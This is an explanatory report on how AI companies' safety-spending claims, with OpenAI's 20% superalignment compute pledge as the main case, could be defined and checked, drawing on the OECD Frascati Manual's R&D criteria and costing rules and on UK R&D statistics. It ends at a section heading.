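# Classifying and auditing AI safety spending: precedents from R&amp;D statistics, green capital expenditure and greenwashing enforcement

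## AI safety spending claims and three precedents for checking them

Companies that develop AI systems sometimes state that part of their money, staff or computing power goes to making those systems safe. This is a spending claim, a public statement that an amount or share of an organisation's resources goes, or will go, to a named purpose. Outsiders tend to treat the figure as a measure of how seriously a company takes the risks of its technology. They can seldom test it, because there is no agreed rule for which costs count as safety spending and no one is responsible for checking the figures. Other fields faced this problem earlier. Statisticians had to decide what counts as research and development (R&D), the European Union had to decide which investments count as "green", and regulators in many countries pursue companies that make false environmental claims.

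### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Probably the best-known claim about AI safety resources comes from OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new research team they would lead together. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run AI systems.

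Leike and Sutskever argued that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising the AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This plan was the reason for choosing compute as the unit, and it made a large allocation part of the research method as well as a sign of good intentions.

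The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. A few days later Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Senior executives also routinely turned down the team's requests for "flex" compute, the extra GPU capacity that OpenAI researchers can request for projects that come up between quarterly reviews.

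One of these sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, the shares they had earned in OpenAI, or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back those shares if they criticised it in public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Anonymity makes the sources' account harder to test. They all agreed on the main point but differed on the timing of the trouble over compute. Five said it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, while one said the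 team had faced it from the beginning. Leike had also written, under his own name, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", though he gave no figure.

According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, which got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew didn't state the total or the period used to calculate that percentage, and it didn't include a reply from OpenAI to the figure.

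OpenAI did not answer Fortune's requests for comment in 2024, but it did answer politicians. Five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment. If so, they wanted a description of the steps, and if not, the percentage of computing resources actually going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would keep its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's.

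### What OpenAI left undefined

The two accounts can both be true. Kahn's sources described what one team received, while OpenAI had pledged compute to a purpose and expected "many teams to contribute" to it. This ambiguity is a weakness in a public commitment. To check a spending claim, an outsider needs to know five things: which activity counts, what total the share refers to, when the resources will arrive, what evidence will show that they did, and what happens if they do not.

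In 2023 OpenAI named a fairly narrow activity, superintelligence alignment. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. A year later the category had widened. Bloomberg described the promise in Kwon's letter as covering "safety-related research", and a post by Altman of 1 August 2024, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, referred to "safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon was right that the original pledge was not to a single team. But superintelligence alignment is much narrower than safety across a whole company, and under the wider description OpenAI could count work that it was already doing in July 2023. The share would then rise even if no additional computing power went to superintelligence alignment.

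The total is also unclear, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had "secured to date", and "secured" could cover chips already running, capacity under contract for later delivery, or both. The phrase does fix the total at its July 2023 level, which matters because the industry's computing capacity grows quickly. If a company has 100 units of capacity when it makes such a pledge, and its capacity doubles every year, it could keep its word on the most generous reading by giving 20 units to safety in each of the four years. The safety share of its current capacity would still fall from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The doubling is hypothetical, but any growth would lower the share. Readers easily miss this because neither the senators' question about 20% "of its computing resources" nor Altman's post gives a date for the total.

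Timing changes the size of the pledge by a further factor of four, because compute can mean either a fleet of chips that keeps working year after year or a fixed quantity of processing that a company uses up. With a fleet of 100 units, one-fifth of the machines for four years comes to 80 unit-years of work. One-fifth of a single year's output, spread over four years, comes to 20 unit-years, or 5 a year. The third possibility that Kahn's source mentioned also adds up to 20, with 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and 14 to 17 in the last.

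The third reading, which allows back-loading, is consistent with the New Yorker's figure. A team that received 1–2% in its first year got far less than "20% each year" and well under "5% a year", but on the back-loaded reading it was on schedule, and nobody could show otherwise before July 2027. There is no sign that OpenAI had such a schedule, and the refused requests and the fact that the team never heard of a plan suggest that it had none. Still, the published wording allows one, and on that reading the promise could not be broken for four years, so it gave very little assurance in the meantime.

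OpenAI did not commit to providing any evidence, whether a yearly figure, a named record or access for an outside reader. What the public knows comes from people who believed they were risking their livelihoods by talking, and from one investigation published three years after the pledge. The company has since given some outsiders access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These evaluations concern how the models behave and how the company controls them. To verify a share of compute, an assessor would need other material, such as the quarterly allocations and the logs of what ran on which machines.

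OpenAI also set no consequence for failing to meet the pledge. It disbanded the team with more than three of the four years remaining, and its terms did not require it to explain why. The senators' letter requested information but carried no penalty for an inadequate answer. That left only damage to the company's reputation, and the vagueness of the pledge limited even that, because critics who say OpenAI broke its promise must first establish what it promised.

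### Numerator, denominator, capex and opex

A safety share is a fraction whose numerator is the spending labelled "safety" and whose denominator is the total against which the company measures it. Accountants divide spending into two kinds. Capital expenditure (capex) buys assets that last beyond the year, such as buildings, equipment and software that the company records as an asset. Operating expenditure (opex) is spending that the company charges to the year in which it occurs, such as most salaries and rented computing.

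Take an imaginary AI company that spends $100 million in a year. It pays $60 million for servers that it will use for five years, which is capex, and $40 million for salaries and rented computing, which is opex. Its safety group accounts for $8 million of the opex and for $2 million of the new servers. The company can now publish several percentages, all of them correct:

| Basis | Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
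|---|---|---|---|
| Opex only | $8 million | $40 million | 20% |
| Opex plus one year's wear on the servers | $8.4 million | $52 million | about 16% |
| All spending in the year | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Capex only | $2 million | $60 million | about 3% |

The second row uses depreciation, which spreads the price of an asset over the years of its use. It counts one-fifth of each amount, which is $12 million of the $60 million and $0.4 million of the safety group's $2 million. A company that wants to look generous will choose the first row, and a reader who does not know the denominator cannot tell. If the company rented the safety group's servers next year and kept buying the rest, its opex share would rise and its capex share would fall to zero, even though the same people would be doing the same work on similar machines.

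OpenAI made its pledge in compute, which is neither capex nor opex. A physical unit like this is useful because it applies equally whether the company owns its chips or rents them. But an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one and is worth less money. If the team did work on the oldest hardware, as the New Yorker found, then 2% of the chips would have accounted for less than 2% of the processing and an even smaller share of the whole fleet's value.

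### Three precedents

The oldest of the three precedents is the Frascati Manual, the standard of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for defining and measuring R&D. National experts discussed the first draft in Frascati, Italy, in 1963, and the current edition dates from 2015. The Manual classifies activities, which must pass five tests to count as R&D, and explains how to calculate their cost. National statistical offices use it to survey firms, universities and public bodies. A firm gains little by reporting a high figure, because the office publishes totals for whole industries and countries and keeps individual answers confidential. When a government offers tax relief for R&D under a similar definition, however, a firm can lower its tax bill by describing more of its spending as R&D. A definition that statisticians wrote for honest respondents then has to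 work for firms with a motive to stretch it.

The EU Taxonomy is a legal list of economic activities, with the criteria each must meet before a company may call it environmentally sustainable. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted the underlying law in 2020, and the European Commission writes the detailed criteria. The list covers activities rather than whole companies, so a cement maker can have one production line that qualifies and several that don't. Companies under the reporting rules publish the share of their turnover, capex and opex that is Taxonomy-aligned, meaning that it belongs to listed activities that meet all the criteria. A high share can help a company attract investors and lenders who want green assets, though it brings no payment from the state. The capex share is particularly important to a company whose current business is polluting, because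 a change of direction would show up first in new investment.

The third precedent is the enforcement of law against greenwashing, which means making environmental claims that are false, misleading or unsupported. No single body created this precedent, and the authorities that pursue greenwashing include consumer-protection agencies, advertising regulators, financial supervisors and courts. They mostly apply general rules against deceiving customers or investors, many of which are older than the term. They judge a company's statements, such as a product label, a sentence in a fund's prospectus or a promise in an annual report, regardless of what its accounts show. These statements can attract customers who will pay more for a greener product, or investors who would otherwise put their money elsewhere. The authority asks what evidence the company has for its claim, and a company without good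 evidence may have to withdraw the claim, compensate the people it misled or pay a fine.

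## Defining what counts: the Frascati Manual's tests for R&amp;D

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new uses for existing knowledge. The knowledge can concern culture and society as well as nature, so historians can do R&D as well as chemists. The definition covers basic research, which seeks knowledge without any particular use in view, and applied research, which seeks it for a specific practical aim. It also covers experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes and must produce additional knowledge in doing so.

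Experimental development is the hardest of the three to delimit, because much of the development companies do produces no new knowledge. The OECD warns against confusing it with "product development", which is the whole process of taking a product from first idea to sale. Experimental development is one possible stage of that process, and some companies bring products to market without it. The 2015 edition sets out five criteria that an activity must meet, to show where the stage begins and ends. Earlier editions contained the same ideas but did not gather them in one place. Several countries tested the list in interviews with potential R&D performers while the OECD was revising the Manual.

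### The five criteria

The activity must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

A company's work is novel only if the findings are new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying a rival's product, or taking it apart to see how it works, does not count, even if the company learns from it. Repeating an earlier experiment can count if it turns up discrepancies. A new product alone does not meet the criterion, which requires new knowledge.

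Creative work aims at new concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge, so routine changes to products and processes do not count. Processing data is not R&D, for example, but developing a new method of processing data can be. This criterion overlaps with novelty but requires more. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the Manual, explains that an obvious idea fails the creativity test even if nobody in the industry has used it before.

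Uncertainty means that nobody can say precisely at the outset what a project will achieve or how much time and money it will take. Under this criterion, the OECD counts a model that tests a technical concept with a high risk of failure as R&D, but not a pre-production unit that a company builds to obtain a technical or legal certificate. According to the 2025 draft, the uncertainty must also be scientific or technical. A company that knows how to make a product but not whether anyone will buy it faces only commercial uncertainty.

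To be systematic, the work needs a plan, a budget and records of the process and outcome. An employee who makes a discovery by chance while tinkering, without a plan or notes, has not done R&D in this sense. The criterion has a practical purpose because, as the OECD points out in the draft, it is difficult to assess claims of novelty, creativity or uncertainty without plans and budgets.

Finally, the results must be recorded so that other researchers can use or reproduce them. A company may keep its findings secret from competitors as long as its own researchers can use the record. Failures also count, since a record of a hypothesis that proved wrong can save the next team from repeating the mistake.

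Any one of these criteria alone would admit a lot of ordinary work. An annual audit, for example, is systematic. A musician's performance is creative, but the OECD normally excludes artistic performance because the artist seeks new expression rather than new knowledge, and because others cannot reproduce whatever knowledge it yields. Design comes closer to qualifying, since designers often aim at something new, work creatively in a dedicated team and produce documents that others can use. The OECD still separates design from R&D, mainly because skilled designers are unlikely to be truly uncertain about whether they can deliver. An architect drawing a standard building can be confident of the result, but one who adds untried features may need some R&D to find out whether they will work. If meeting most of the criteria were enough, companies could count much of their design budget as R&D.

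### Judging projects and institutions

Statisticians usually apply the criteria to a project, meaning a set of activities that an organisation manages for a specific purpose, with its own objectives and expected outcomes. They consider the project's purpose because a single task often doesn't reveal it. For example, a hospital laboratory may run the same blood test for routine medical checks and for a programme that follows patients on a new drug, but only the testing for the drug programme is R&D.

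Judging the project as a whole also allows routine but necessary work to count as R&D. The OECD gives the example of routine software that makes laboratory equipment record the data for an experiment. The software does not have to be novel, because the whole project meets the criteria. The company should ask whether the project would be viable without the software, and whether the software serves only that project. If it has other uses, the company should exclude at least part of the cost. But a large commercial project does not count entirely as R&D just because one part of it needed some research.

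At some institutions, such as research institutes and research universities, nearly every project would meet the five criteria, so testing each one would waste effort. The OECD therefore allows an "institutional approach", in which statisticians treat most projects there as R&D. It also recommends this approach for philosophy and religious studies, where it could find no general rule beyond strict use of the five criteria. A historical study of a religion may therefore count as R&D if a university scholar writes it, but not if an independent author writes an equally good one.

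Businesses cannot use this shortcut and have to check their projects against the criteria, as do institutions only partly devoted to research. Even a unit whose main activity is R&D should leave out work done chiefly for other purposes, such as quality control for a factory. Similarly, the OECD counts a library that mainly serves a laboratory's researchers, but not a documentation centre open to all of a firm's staff, even if the centre shares a building with the research unit.

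### Where R&D stops inside a company

Many activities between a research result and a finished product contain some R&D, and the OECD rules on the main ones in a table of borderline cases:

| Activity | Treatment | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Include | While the main aim is further improvement |
| Pilot plants | Include | While the main purpose is R&D |
| Industrial design | Split | Include design needed during R&D; exclude design for the production process |
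| Industrial engineering and tooling up | Split | Include "feedback" R&D and tooling up in innovation processes; exclude work for production |
| Trial production | Split | Include if it involves full-scale testing followed by further design and engineering |
| Pre-production development | Exclude | None listed |
| After-sales service and troubleshooting | Exclude | Except "feedback" R&D |
| Patent and licence work | Exclude | Except patent work directly connected with R&D projects |
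| Routine tests | Exclude | Even when R&D staff run them |
| Data collection | Exclude | Except as an integral part of R&D |
| Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations | Exclude | None listed |

Whether a prototype or pilot plant counts as R&D depends on its primary purpose. A pilot plant is a trial version of a production facility, run to gain experience and collect engineering data. It counts as R&D as long as that is the main reason for running it, even if the company sells the output. Once the company starts to run it as a normal commercial unit, it no longer counts, even if it is still called a pilot plant. The first ship in a new line of icebreakers is harder to classify, because the owner may use it for research and for breaking ice at the same time. In such cases the OECD counts only the additional cost due to the ship's experimental nature.

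The same reasoning explains why the table excludes routine tests even when R&D staff carry them out. Otherwise, a company could reclassify all of its quality control as R&D by moving the inspectors to another department. Routine compliance may be expensive and essential to public safety, but checking a product against an existing standard applies knowledge rather than adding to it. Developing a substantially better method of testing does count as R&D.

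"Feedback" R&D is research that a company has to resume after handing a product over to its production units. Most problems at that stage are faults that engineers can fix with minor changes, and this troubleshooting does not count as R&D. Occasionally a problem has no known solution and requires new research, which the OECD counts as R&D however late it comes.

### One project from start to finish

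An imaginary manufacturer wants to build a pump for an acid that destroys every seal used in its industry. It first confirms that no competitor has solved the problem, because copying a rival's seal would fail the novelty criterion. Its chemists then propose a coating based on a reaction that nobody has used for this purpose, which is creative, whereas thickening the old seal would be routine. They cannot tell whether the coating will hold or how many attempts it will take, so the outcome is uncertain. The company gives them a budget, a lead researcher and a plan, which makes the work systematic. They also log every coating, including the ones that fail, so that another team could reproduce the results, which satisfies the last of the five criteria.

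The team makes several prototypes and runs them for long periods in different strengths of acid. The early ones leak, and the chemists use the results to change the coating. In the fourteenth month a prototype passes, and the engineers finish the last modifications. R&D ends there because no technical uncertainty remains about the seal, and building more pumps of the same design will not produce new knowledge.

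The same engineers may spend another year on the project without doing any more R&D. They build three copies for a customer who cannot wait for the factory, send other units for safety certification, and adjust the welding machines until the production line runs at full speed. The definition excludes all of this work, although the company could not sell the pump without it.

Six months later, pumps in a cold region begin to leak and nobody can explain why. If the cause is a loose bolt, the repair is troubleshooting. If the chemists have to investigate how the coating behaves at low temperatures, their work is "feedback" R&D, and the company can count it as such. A project can therefore stop counting as R&D and later count again, so the company needs to know what people were doing at each stage as well as which project they worked on.

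### Clinical trials and software

For new medicines, the OECD replaces some of this judgement with a convention. Companies test a new drug on volunteers in four standard phases. For international comparisons, statisticians can treat the first three, which take place before the company has permission to manufacture the drug, as R&D. Phase 4 takes place after approval and counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance.

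Strict use of the five criteria might not classify phase 3 trials as R&D. These trials help a company obtain legal approval, and the OECD excludes prototypes that serve that purpose. But a drug can still fail in phase 3, so the outcome is uncertain. Statisticians in two countries could reasonably disagree, and their national totals would then differ for reasons unrelated to the amount of research. The convention settles the question by using the drug's approval date, which an outsider can easily check. This may count some routine work as R&D, so the OECD warns that not everything a company does before approval qualifies, particularly during the long wait that may follow phase 3, when the company starts on marketing and process development.

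The Frascati Manual counts a software project as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small, and a change to an existing program can qualify, but using software for a new purpose is not an advance in itself. Work described as "security" may or may not be R&D. Creating original encryption or security techniques counts, but using standard methods of encryption and security verification does not. Creating more efficient algorithms based on new techniques also counts, while adding user functions to an existing application does not.

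### Engineering judgement and missing results

The criteria do not settle every case. The OECD accepts that in defence and aerospace projects it is hard to define when experimental development becomes "pre-production development", which is non-experimental work on a product before it goes into production. Deciding when the work is no longer novel requires "engineering judgement".

The OECD illustrates this with a fighter-bomber whose pre-production aircraft is being flight-tested. The developer may need up to ten more airframes to make the aircraft work with the rest of an air defence system, and the flight tests for this stage can be the largest cost before production. Much of the work is R&D, because engineers are combining components that nobody has combined before, but some of it lacks the necessary novelty. Engineers acting in good faith could draw the line in different places, and at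 this stage a small difference in judgement could change how a large sum is classified.

The statisticians accept this partly because the Manual has to work for very different industries and economies, and survey respondents have to be able to apply it. The OECD describes it as a set of proposed guidelines, which national experts discuss at length and agree by consensus. For mineral exploration, the experts did choose the simpler rule. They would in theory like to count geological research that a mining company does as a minor part of its prospecting, but they left it out because they could not write a precise definition that would mean much to the people filling in the forms.

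They also value stability. During the last revision, users told the OECD that they wanted a consistent definition and an unbroken historical series, and many countries refer to the Manual in their laws. If a company classifies its spending imperfectly but in the same way every year, its figures still show whether its R&D is growing. Switching to a better classification would make the total more accurate but harder to compare with earlier years.

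This is a good defence of national statistics but a weaker one of any single company's figure. Across thousands of firms, some will count too much and others too little, so part of the error may cancel out, which can't happen with one firm's number. The defence also fails if most firms err in the same direction. The OECD's 2025 draft describes a possible problem of this kind, a perceived, and perhaps growing, unwillingness among companies to separate R&D from other technology work, which can lead them to report everything as R&D or not respond at all.

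The OECD's example of this reluctance is Amazon, which does not report R&D separately in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon argued that its staff research, develop and maintain new and existing products at the same time, so any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with the way it innovates. It was objecting to American accounting rules, but the OECD considers their lists of included and excluded activities highly comparable with the Manual's. The fighter-bomber example supports Amazon's point about precision, but an imprecise line can still be useful. The OECD also notes that Amazon's published accounts include amounts for R&D tax credits, which suggests that the company can separate R&D when it has a reason to.

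A second limit is that R&D spending does not measure results. The definition depends on what the researchers set out to do, and the criteria expressly include projects that fail. If one company spends $50 million on a successful drug and another spends $100 million on a drug that does nothing, the second reports twice as much R&D.

The OECD gives several reasons for counting money and people rather than results. The effects of research may take a long time to appear, and they may appear elsewhere and benefit organisations that had no part in the work. They also depend on other factors, so it is hard to say how much of an outcome the research produced. Statisticians surveying R&D can directly measure only a small part of its output. A definition based on success would also conflict with the uncertainty criterion, because it would exclude many of the projects whose outcomes were most in doubt.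 The OECD calls measuring resources a first step towards learning how to direct them, and does not present spending as a substitute for results. It also declines to advise governments on whether their R&D spending targets are appropriate.

### OECD guidance on software and AI since 2015

In February 2025 the working party of national experts responsible for the Manual had chosen to supplement it, starting with software, and had no plans for a wholesale revision. The experts acknowledged in the OECD's draft annex that the Manual should arguably have given software more space, and that it is one of the main sources of the questions they receive, perhaps the main one. Small differences in interpretation can now have large effects on R&D totals. In the United States, nearly 43% of the R&D that businesses performed in 2021 was for software products or software embedded in other products and projects.

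The OECD published the final guidance on 30 June 2025, after a public consultation. It follows the framework of the 2015 edition and, according to the OECD's summary, includes recommendations on machine learning, the branch of AI in which developers train a model on data instead of writing all its rules by hand.

The February draft shows why such projects are difficult to classify. Developers can repair faulty code and run it again as often as they like, whereas a crashed aircraft prototype is lost. They tend to repeatedly test and change a product that customers may already be using, so there is often no clear equivalent of the month in which the pump passed its tests.

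The OECD therefore assesses a machine-learning project phase by phase. Collecting and cleaning data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project, so a company should exclude the cost if the data also serve its ongoing business. Building and training the model will in most cases be experimental development at best, even if the staff call it "research". The presumption against counting work as R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintaining a finished system, unless the developers have to rework the whole cycle.

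Evaluation and deployment come between training and maintenance. The OECD compares evaluation, in which developers decide whether a model is ready for use, with phase 3 clinical trials, and deployment with phase 4. The medical rule is easy to apply because all phase 3 trials can count as R&D, but an evaluation counts only if the R&D part of the project needs it and it resolves the right kind of uncertainty. Evaluation also includes checks against industrial, ethical and legal standards, and the Manual would presumably exclude routine checks of this kind as compliance work. Two companies could run the same tests on similar models and classify them differently, and an outsider would need the project records to know which was right.

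The OECD also expects automation to affect what counts as R&D. As developers automate more of their data preparation and model building, these tasks may become routine, and statisticians may have to reconsider whether to record them as R&D. A task that qualified in 2015 can stop qualifying without any change to the definition, because novelty and uncertainty depend on what the industry already knows how to do.

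## Counting the cost: staff time, shared equipment and outsourced work

Once a company decides which projects meet the five criteria, it has to work out what they cost. Its accounts may not show this, since accountants often record salaries, rent and machines by department rather than by project. The OECD acknowledges that some companies lack the detailed figures a survey asks for, or would find them too burdensome to extract. Companies therefore have to estimate much of the total, and the Frascati Manual gives rules for doing so.

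### Performed and purchased R&D

The OECD separates the R&D that an organisation performs from the R&D that it pays others to perform. Statisticians count only performed R&D in national totals, whoever paid for it. A laboratory funded entirely by government grants therefore reports all of its research spending as performed R&D. If a company commissions all its research from a university, it reports no performed R&D, although statisticians may ask separately how much it bought.

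Performed R&D includes both current and capital costs, which correspond roughly to opex and capex. The main current cost is usually labour, which covers wages, bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes. Other current costs include materials, electricity, rent and a share of overheads, but not interest. Capital costs are the land, buildings, equipment, software and patents that the company acquires to use in R&D for more than a year.

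Whether outside help counts as performed or purchased R&D depends mainly on who runs the work. If a consultant joins a company's own project and works under its managers, the fee is one of the company's current costs for performed R&D. If the company commissions a separate piece of research from the consultant, it has purchased R&D. Similarly, when a company pays another firm for routine sample analysis that its own project needs, the bill is part of its performed R&D, but a self-contained research project that a contractor designs and runs is the contractor's R&D. A company could therefore inflate its performed R&D by describing a commissioned study as support for its own project.

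### Staff time

People who work on R&D often do other things too, so the OECD measures their work in full-time equivalents (FTE). It divides the hours a person spends on R&D in a year by the hours a full-time employee conventionally works. Ten full-time employees who each spend 40% of their time on R&D make 4 FTE. If each costs $100,000 a year, their company should report $400,000 in R&D labour costs, not $1 million.

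The full-time equivalent (FTE) calculation also accounts for part-time and temporary work. Someone who works 40% of normal hours, spends 60% of that time on R&D and is active for only half the year contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. The OECD advises leaving out people who contribute less than 0.1 FTE, which is about 20 working days a year. It also recommends collecting headcounts, mainly to describe who the researchers are, but prefers FTE for comparing countries.

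Technicians, research managers and clerical staff count as R&D personnel if they contribute directly to a project. An accountant who manages one research team's budget counts, but an accountant in the central finance office does not. The R&D total still includes part of the cost of central accountants, cleaners and security guards as overhead.

Few companies record what every employee does each hour. If managers estimate that the ten people spend 50% of their time on R&D instead of 40%, the company gains one FTE and its labour costs for R&D rise by a quarter, even though the work is the same. Overtime can also raise the FTE count, because the formula divides actual hours spent on R&D by the conventional hours of a full-time job. Suppose a full-time job involves 1,600 hours a year and an engineer works 2,000, half of them on R&D. The engineer counts as 0.625 FTE, even though R&D took up only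 half of the time worked. The OECD caps each person at one FTE a year, but the engineer is below that limit.

### Overheads, equipment and buildings

Companies also have to divide overheads and shared equipment between R&D and other work. For equipment, the OECD suggests several methods, including dividing by the share of users who are R&D staff, the share of time in use or the share of floor space. These methods can give very different answers. If our ten people share a building with 40 full-time colleagues who do no R&D, they make up 20% of the staff, but the time they spend on R&D is only 8% of everyone's working time.

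Under the Frascati Manual, a company reports capital spending in full in the year of purchase and leaves out depreciation, because including both would count the same purchase twice. A company that buys $60 million of servers solely for R&D and uses them for five years would report $60 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, instead of $12 million a year in depreciation. If it rented similar servers, it would report the rent every year.

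This rule suits statisticians, who can trace a purchase more easily than they can estimate the yearly cost of using an asset, but it can make one company's annual figure misleading. A company that pays for a new laboratory and does no research that year still reports the whole price as R&D performed. It doesn't subtract anything if it later sells the building. A company could choose to publicise the year in which it bought the most equipment.

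The additional-cost rule for the first icebreaker in a new line also applies to plants that serve two purposes from the start, such as the first power station of a new type. If the plant costs $100 million and a conventional one would cost $80 million, the company should report $20 million as R&D.

The $80 million is the weakest figure because it is the estimated price of a plant that nobody will build. Lowering that estimate by 12.5%, to $70 million, would raise the company's reported R&D spending by half, from $20 million to $30 million. If the company described the whole project as a pilot plant run mainly for research, it could report all $100 million, without deducting any income from selling the output. The OECD foresees a similar temptation with large facilities that are the first of their kind, and tells companies to count only the costs they can specifically identify as capital for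 R&D.

Small choices about how to count several costs can add up to a large difference in the total. Suppose the pump manufacturer employs 50 full-time staff, including ten engineers who spend part of their time on the new seal. It also buys a test rig that 20 people use and commissions a study from an outside laboratory.

| Cost | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers at $100,000 each | 40% of their time: $400,000 | 50% of their time: $500,000 |
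| Overheads of $1 million | 4 of 50 FTE: $80,000 | 10 of 50 people: $200,000 |
| Test rig costing $600,000 | 20% of its running time: $120,000 | 10 of its 20 users: $300,000 |
| Outside study costing $200,000 | Purchased R&D: $0 | Support for the company's own project: $200,000 |
| **R&D performed** | **$600,000** | **$1.2 million** |

The higher total is twice the lower one, although both cover the same work and use the same definition of R&D. Some of the difference comes from legitimate choices. The OECD itself suggests dividing equipment costs by the number of users, and an honest manager could remember 40% as 50%. The study is the only item that has to go in one column or the other, and an outsider would need to read the contract to know which.

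### Why performer and funder report separately

Outsourced R&D can be counted more than once, because one organisation pays for it and another performs it. For example, a drug company might pay a research contractor $50 million to run a phase 3 trial, and the contractor might pay hospitals $20 million of this to recruit and test patients. The OECD would have the drug company report $50 million as purchased R&D and the contractor report the cost of the whole trial as R&D it performed. The hospitals would report nothing, because they supply a service to the contractor's project. If all three reported these sums as R&D they had performed, $50 million of research would appear in the national total as $120 million.

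The OECD strongly recommends basing R&D totals on reports from the organisations that perform the work. A performer is best placed to know whether the money went on R&D, how much it spent and in which year. The price a funder pays usually includes the performer's profit and depreciation, so the funder's figure can be higher even when both reports are correct. In defence, governments sometimes report funding more R&D than their contractors report performing, partly because a single contract may cover both research and production.

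This system still relies on both sides classifying the work the same way. If the buyer treats a contract as purchased R&D and the contractor treats it as a routine service, neither reports having performed it. If both treat the work as their own R&D, it enters the total twice.

The OECD accepts that adding the R&D a single organisation buys to the R&D it performs gives a fuller picture of its activity. Large companies often combine the two in their annual reports, since accounting standards allow them to include research that others carry out for their benefit. Adding these combined figures across an industry could count the same work more than once.

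### Two counts of business R&D in the UK

The UK has two official measures of business R&D, both of which use definitions from the Frascati Manual. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys a sample of businesses, while HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, adds up the spending on which companies claim tax relief. ONS (2022) reported that the HMRC total for the 2020–21 tax year exceeded the survey estimate for 2020 by £11.2 billion, or 42%. In most countries, the survey gives the higher figure.

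The Soft Machines blog post *Is the UK economy more R&D intensive than we've thought?* gave two possible reasons why the tax data showed more R&D than the survey. Companies might have stretched the definition of R&D to obtain tax relief, or the survey might have missed research by small firms. ONS investigated by comparing the records of individual businesses. Darren Morgan of ONS told the UK Parliament that the figures for big companies matched well, but the tax data showed far more small and medium-sized businesses doing R&D than the survey did.

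Many of the missing firms could not have been selected for the R&D survey, because ONS identified businesses that did R&D from their answers to its other surveys. Those surveys went to every business with at least 250 employees but only to a random sample of smaller ones. The method had changed little since the 1980s, when large companies did more of the research. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation (2024), more small firms took up R&D after the government increased their tax relief in 2015, and the old sampling method could not capture the change.

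ONS therefore adjusted its estimates in 2022. Many more firms reported doing R&D in its general business survey than its R&D survey covered, so it scaled up the R&D figures for each size of firm and type of product. This raised the total for 2020 by 60%, to £43.0 billion, which was higher than the tax figure. The estimates for Scotland and Wales more than doubled. The increase came entirely from the change in method, but Grant Fitzner, ONS's chief economist, said in *Revising estimates of R&D spend* that the revisions indicated the government was meeting its R&D targets.

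The comparison is good evidence that the survey had missed small firms, but weaker evidence that the tax claims were accurate, because a company that exaggerates its R&D to HMRC may give ONS the same figure. The adjustment also relied on firms' own statements that they did R&D, and ONS checked its assumption about their average spending against tax claims. The survey could have missed small firms that were also overstating their R&D.

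ONS gave several other reasons for the gap. Companies could claim relief on some research they had bought abroad, about £2 billion in 2019–20, which the survey left out. Some firms do R&D without claiming relief, and claims can rise simply because more firms learn about the scheme. The two measures cover different twelve-month periods, and the tax figures include error and fraud. Companies can also differ in how they interpret the guidance on what counts as R&D, but ONS could not say how much of the gap this explained.

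Since the 2022 survey year, ONS has drawn its sample directly from the national business register and supplemented it with HMRC data. The survey has stayed above the tax figure:

| Survey year and closest tax year | ONS survey | Spending in tax claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, before revision | £26.9 billion | £38.1 billion |
| 2020, after revision | £43.0 billion | £38.1 billion |
| 2023 | £53.2 billion | £46.1 billion |
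| 2024 | about £54.7 billion | £51 billion |

The 2023 figures come from ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025) and HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025). ONS first put the 2024 survey total at £55.6 billion but has since lowered it. Business Quarter's *UK business R&D spending reaches £57bn* (2026) puts the 2025 total £2.3 billion above the revised 2024 figure, which implies about £54.7 billion for 2024. The tax figure for 2024–25 comes from Evans's *UK business R&D spending climbs to £51bn as companies increase investment* (2026). The gap for 2024 is therefore nearly £4 billion, but the two measures are no longer fully independent, because ONS now uses the tax data in its survey design.

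## Preventing relabelling: what R&amp;D tax relief shows

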